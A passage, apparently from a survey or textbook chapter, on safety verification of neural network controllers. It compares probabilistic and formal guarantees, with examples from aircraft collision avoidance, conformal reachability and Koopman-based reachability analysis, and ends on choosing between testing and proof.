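| 6 | −0.209 | −0.270 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | −0.166 | −0.222 | 65 times | 23 times |

They conclude that adaptive sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. The steeper slopes suggest that it also improved the scaling somewhat, although it still becomes more demanding as the dimension grows.

The assumption about density also matters. In a two-dimensional example, a million uniform samples gave an average error of 0.007. When the sampling density fell to zero towards the edge of the starting set, the error was as high as 0.18.

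### Combining proof and probability

A formal tool that finds an unsafe state reachable does not indicate how likely a run is to reach it. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, addressed this for networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the possible situations into cells and used a verification tool to find every piece of advice the network could give in each cell. They then worked backwards from the collision region, computing for each cell

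P(cell) = max over possible advice of Σᵢ pᵢ · (largest P among the cells that outcome i can reach).

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, such as the pilot accelerating the wrong way. Both maximums can only overestimate the danger, so P is an upper bound on the collision probability. Large cells make this bound useless. In a simplified version of the problem, the first division into 340,000 cells gave a bound of 100%. Splitting the critical cells raised their number to 12 million and lowered the bound to 2.7%.

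For the full problem, the probability of a near collision is below 6.05% from every situation 40 seconds ahead. A sampled bound on V(θ) covers only the average over starting states, so it could be low even if a few states always fail. The 6.05% bound rules out such states, but it depends on the assumed probabilities of the pilots' actions, and computing it took about ten days on nine processor cores. Katz and colleagues note that the computation required in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of network inputs, so the method does not suit controllers that use images.

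*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes MOSAIC, a tool that also reduces the closed loop to a finite model with transition probabilities. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a network on its own rather than in a closed loop in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. They use samples to find where the network's output becomes unsafe, then compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability of a safe output.

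Other methods start without a model of the system. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) learn one and use conformal prediction to bound its error along a run. They then check formally that the predicted states, widened by this bound, stay clear of the unsafe region. In a cart-and-pole task, their controllers had useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, compared with at most 20 for controllers from five other training methods.

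However, the guarantee is much weaker than the data allow. They calibrated the error bound on 1,000 runs at 90% coverage and checked 2,000 more starting states. Even if every check succeeds, their formula certifies a safety probability of only 83%. If the 1,000 calibration runs were all safe, the zero-failure bound would certify 99.7% with 95% confidence. The formula also assumes 90% coverage for each starting state separately, but conformal prediction provides it only on average across starting states. Adding the two failure probabilities avoids this assumption and certifies about 87%.

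The extra work is worthwhile if the engineer needs predicted sets as well as a pass rate, for example to train the controller or to check new obstacles without new runs. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2026) computes such sets for a simulated swimmer with 28 state variables, more than twice as many as in any competition benchmark. A neural network maps the state to coordinates in which the motion is nearly linear, which makes the sets easy to propagate. Conformal bounds then widen the sets to cover the remaining error.

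### Choosing the evidence

Direct testing is impractical if failures must be extremely rare. To show that at most one pendulum run in a billion fails, with β = 10⁻⁶, the engineer needs 13.8 billion runs without a failure. At ten seconds each, those runs would take about 4,400 years on hardware. A proof can cover such rare failures if the model includes their cause. If the real hinge can stick but the model has no friction, the proof does not cover that failure. Hardware tests may reveal it if it happens often enough.

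A risk bound offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the conditions. If the rod falls in only 0.1% of random gust sequences but the attacker can produce one of them, the attack always succeeds. A formal certificate covers every gust sequence within the stated limits, so the engineer has to justify only the limits.

Sampling is often the only practical choice for systems with many state variables, large networks or camera images, because the number of test runs it needs does not depend on any of these. It also works without equations for the system, provided the engineer can collect independent runs under realistic conditions.

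Neither method can guarantee the safety of a camera-guided drone with no accurate model and a permitted failure rate of one in a billion. The engineer can try to make safety depend on fewer components, as Clement and colleagues do with backup plans that keep the system safe whatever the network outputs. This approach would still require an accurate model of the drone's motion and reliable measurements of its state, but the proof would not have to cover the network.
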